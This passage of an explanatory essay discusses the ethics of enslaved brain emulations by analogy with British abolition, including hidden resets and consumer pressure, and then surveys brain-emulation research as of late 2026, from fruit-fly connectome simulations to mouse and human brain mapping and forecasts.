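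In their story, though, these arguments change little. Employees with moral doubts quietly leave the company, which protects its reputation through partnerships with old, prestigious institutions. Most people ignore or reject the idea that emulations are conscious, partly because they expect emulations to be useful. Younger people are more open to the idea but have little influence. British voters in 1833 also benefited from slavery, through cheap sugar, but most did not depend on slavery for their living. If emulations did most of the work in an economy, nearly every voter might have something to lose by freeing them.

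Resets would also hide the evidence. In Jamaica, missionaries saw the executions and the ruined chapels, and some testified in London. A reset leaves no body, and the workers who replace the strikers would not remember the strike. Outsiders would need the owner's records or a witness on the staff to learn about it. If they did learn about it and regarded emulations as people, the deletion of 1,000 strikers could affect opinion as the hangings in Jamaica did.

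Customers could put pressure on owners without waiting for a law. The reader who wrote about thin margins argued that if enslaved and free emulations cost nearly the same, such as $1,000 and $1,000.01, even a slight preference for free labor would decide the sale. British families who refused to buy slave-grown sugar gave up much more than a cent. But buyers would need a way to verify which emulations were free, and an owner who controlled the hardware could lie to them. Governments would probably have to inspect the computers, which Hanson thought would be very hard to do on a large scale.

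### The state of brain emulation in late 2026

Researchers are still very far from emulating a human. They have made the most progress with small animals, especially the fruit fly, whose complete wiring diagram, or connectome, they have mapped down to individual synapses.

In October 2026, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues reported a simulation of 172,433 neurons, based on the brain and nerve cord of one female fly (*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*). They used the fly's measured wiring, took the other settings from an earlier model, and did not train the network. In a simulated body, the network found its way around obstacles to 95 percent of the odor sources in their test. A network with the same number of connections for each neuron but shuffled partners reached 18 percent. When the researchers replayed the original network's leg commands with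 its senses switched off, it reached 2 percent. The behavior therefore depended on both the fly's actual wiring and feedback from its surroundings.

The wiring alone was not enough to reproduce every function. Of 15 pathways with known functions, only seven passed all the tests that Minnick and colleagues had set in advance. In the simulation, an odor activated 68 percent of the cells in a region used for learning, compared with 5 to 10 percent in a living fly. To get a realistic response, the researchers had to weaken one class of connections to 15 percent of their original strength. *The cyborg fly* (2026), a study from November, cites several other simulations of the fly's whole nervous system from the same year, including one used to examine which behaviors emerge from the connectome.

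Work on mammal brains is far from complete. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* describes a simulation of the mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. But the largest piece of mouse brain mapped in full detail, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, is one cubic millimeter. The largest mapped piece of human brain is about the same size, roughly a millionth of the whole. It contains about 16,000 neurons, and researchers have fully checked the tracing of only 104.

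Tangermann's *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* reports that a German team showed it could run a network of 20 billion neurons, as many as in the human cerebral cortex, on the supercomputer JUPITER. Thomas Nowotny, a mathematical physicist at the University of Sussex, said that even at that size "we can't make simulations of the brain". The obstacle is measurement. The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* summarizes a review led by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick, which argues that any copy's accuracy depends on how completely and how often researchers can measure the original.

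Some researchers use the language of copying for models much less detailed than an emulation. In November 2026, Stanford University announced a "digital twin" of the human brain. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), it will be an AI model trained on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. It won't be an emulation because it won't reproduce anyone's individual neurons.

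*NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) places a simulation based on a primate's connectome about ten years away. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essayist who spent a year researching the field expects a human emulation within the next few decades, because the estimated cost of mapping a mouse brain has fallen from billions of dollars to about $100 million. But Bradley and Saad write that detailed human emulations may not be feasible for decades, if ever.

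The fly research suggests that the first human emulations would need extensive adjustment before they worked, so their makers would have practice altering a simulated mind before they could copy anyone faithfully. Those early emulations would also probably run on a few of the world's largest computers, where they would have almost no chance of escaping.
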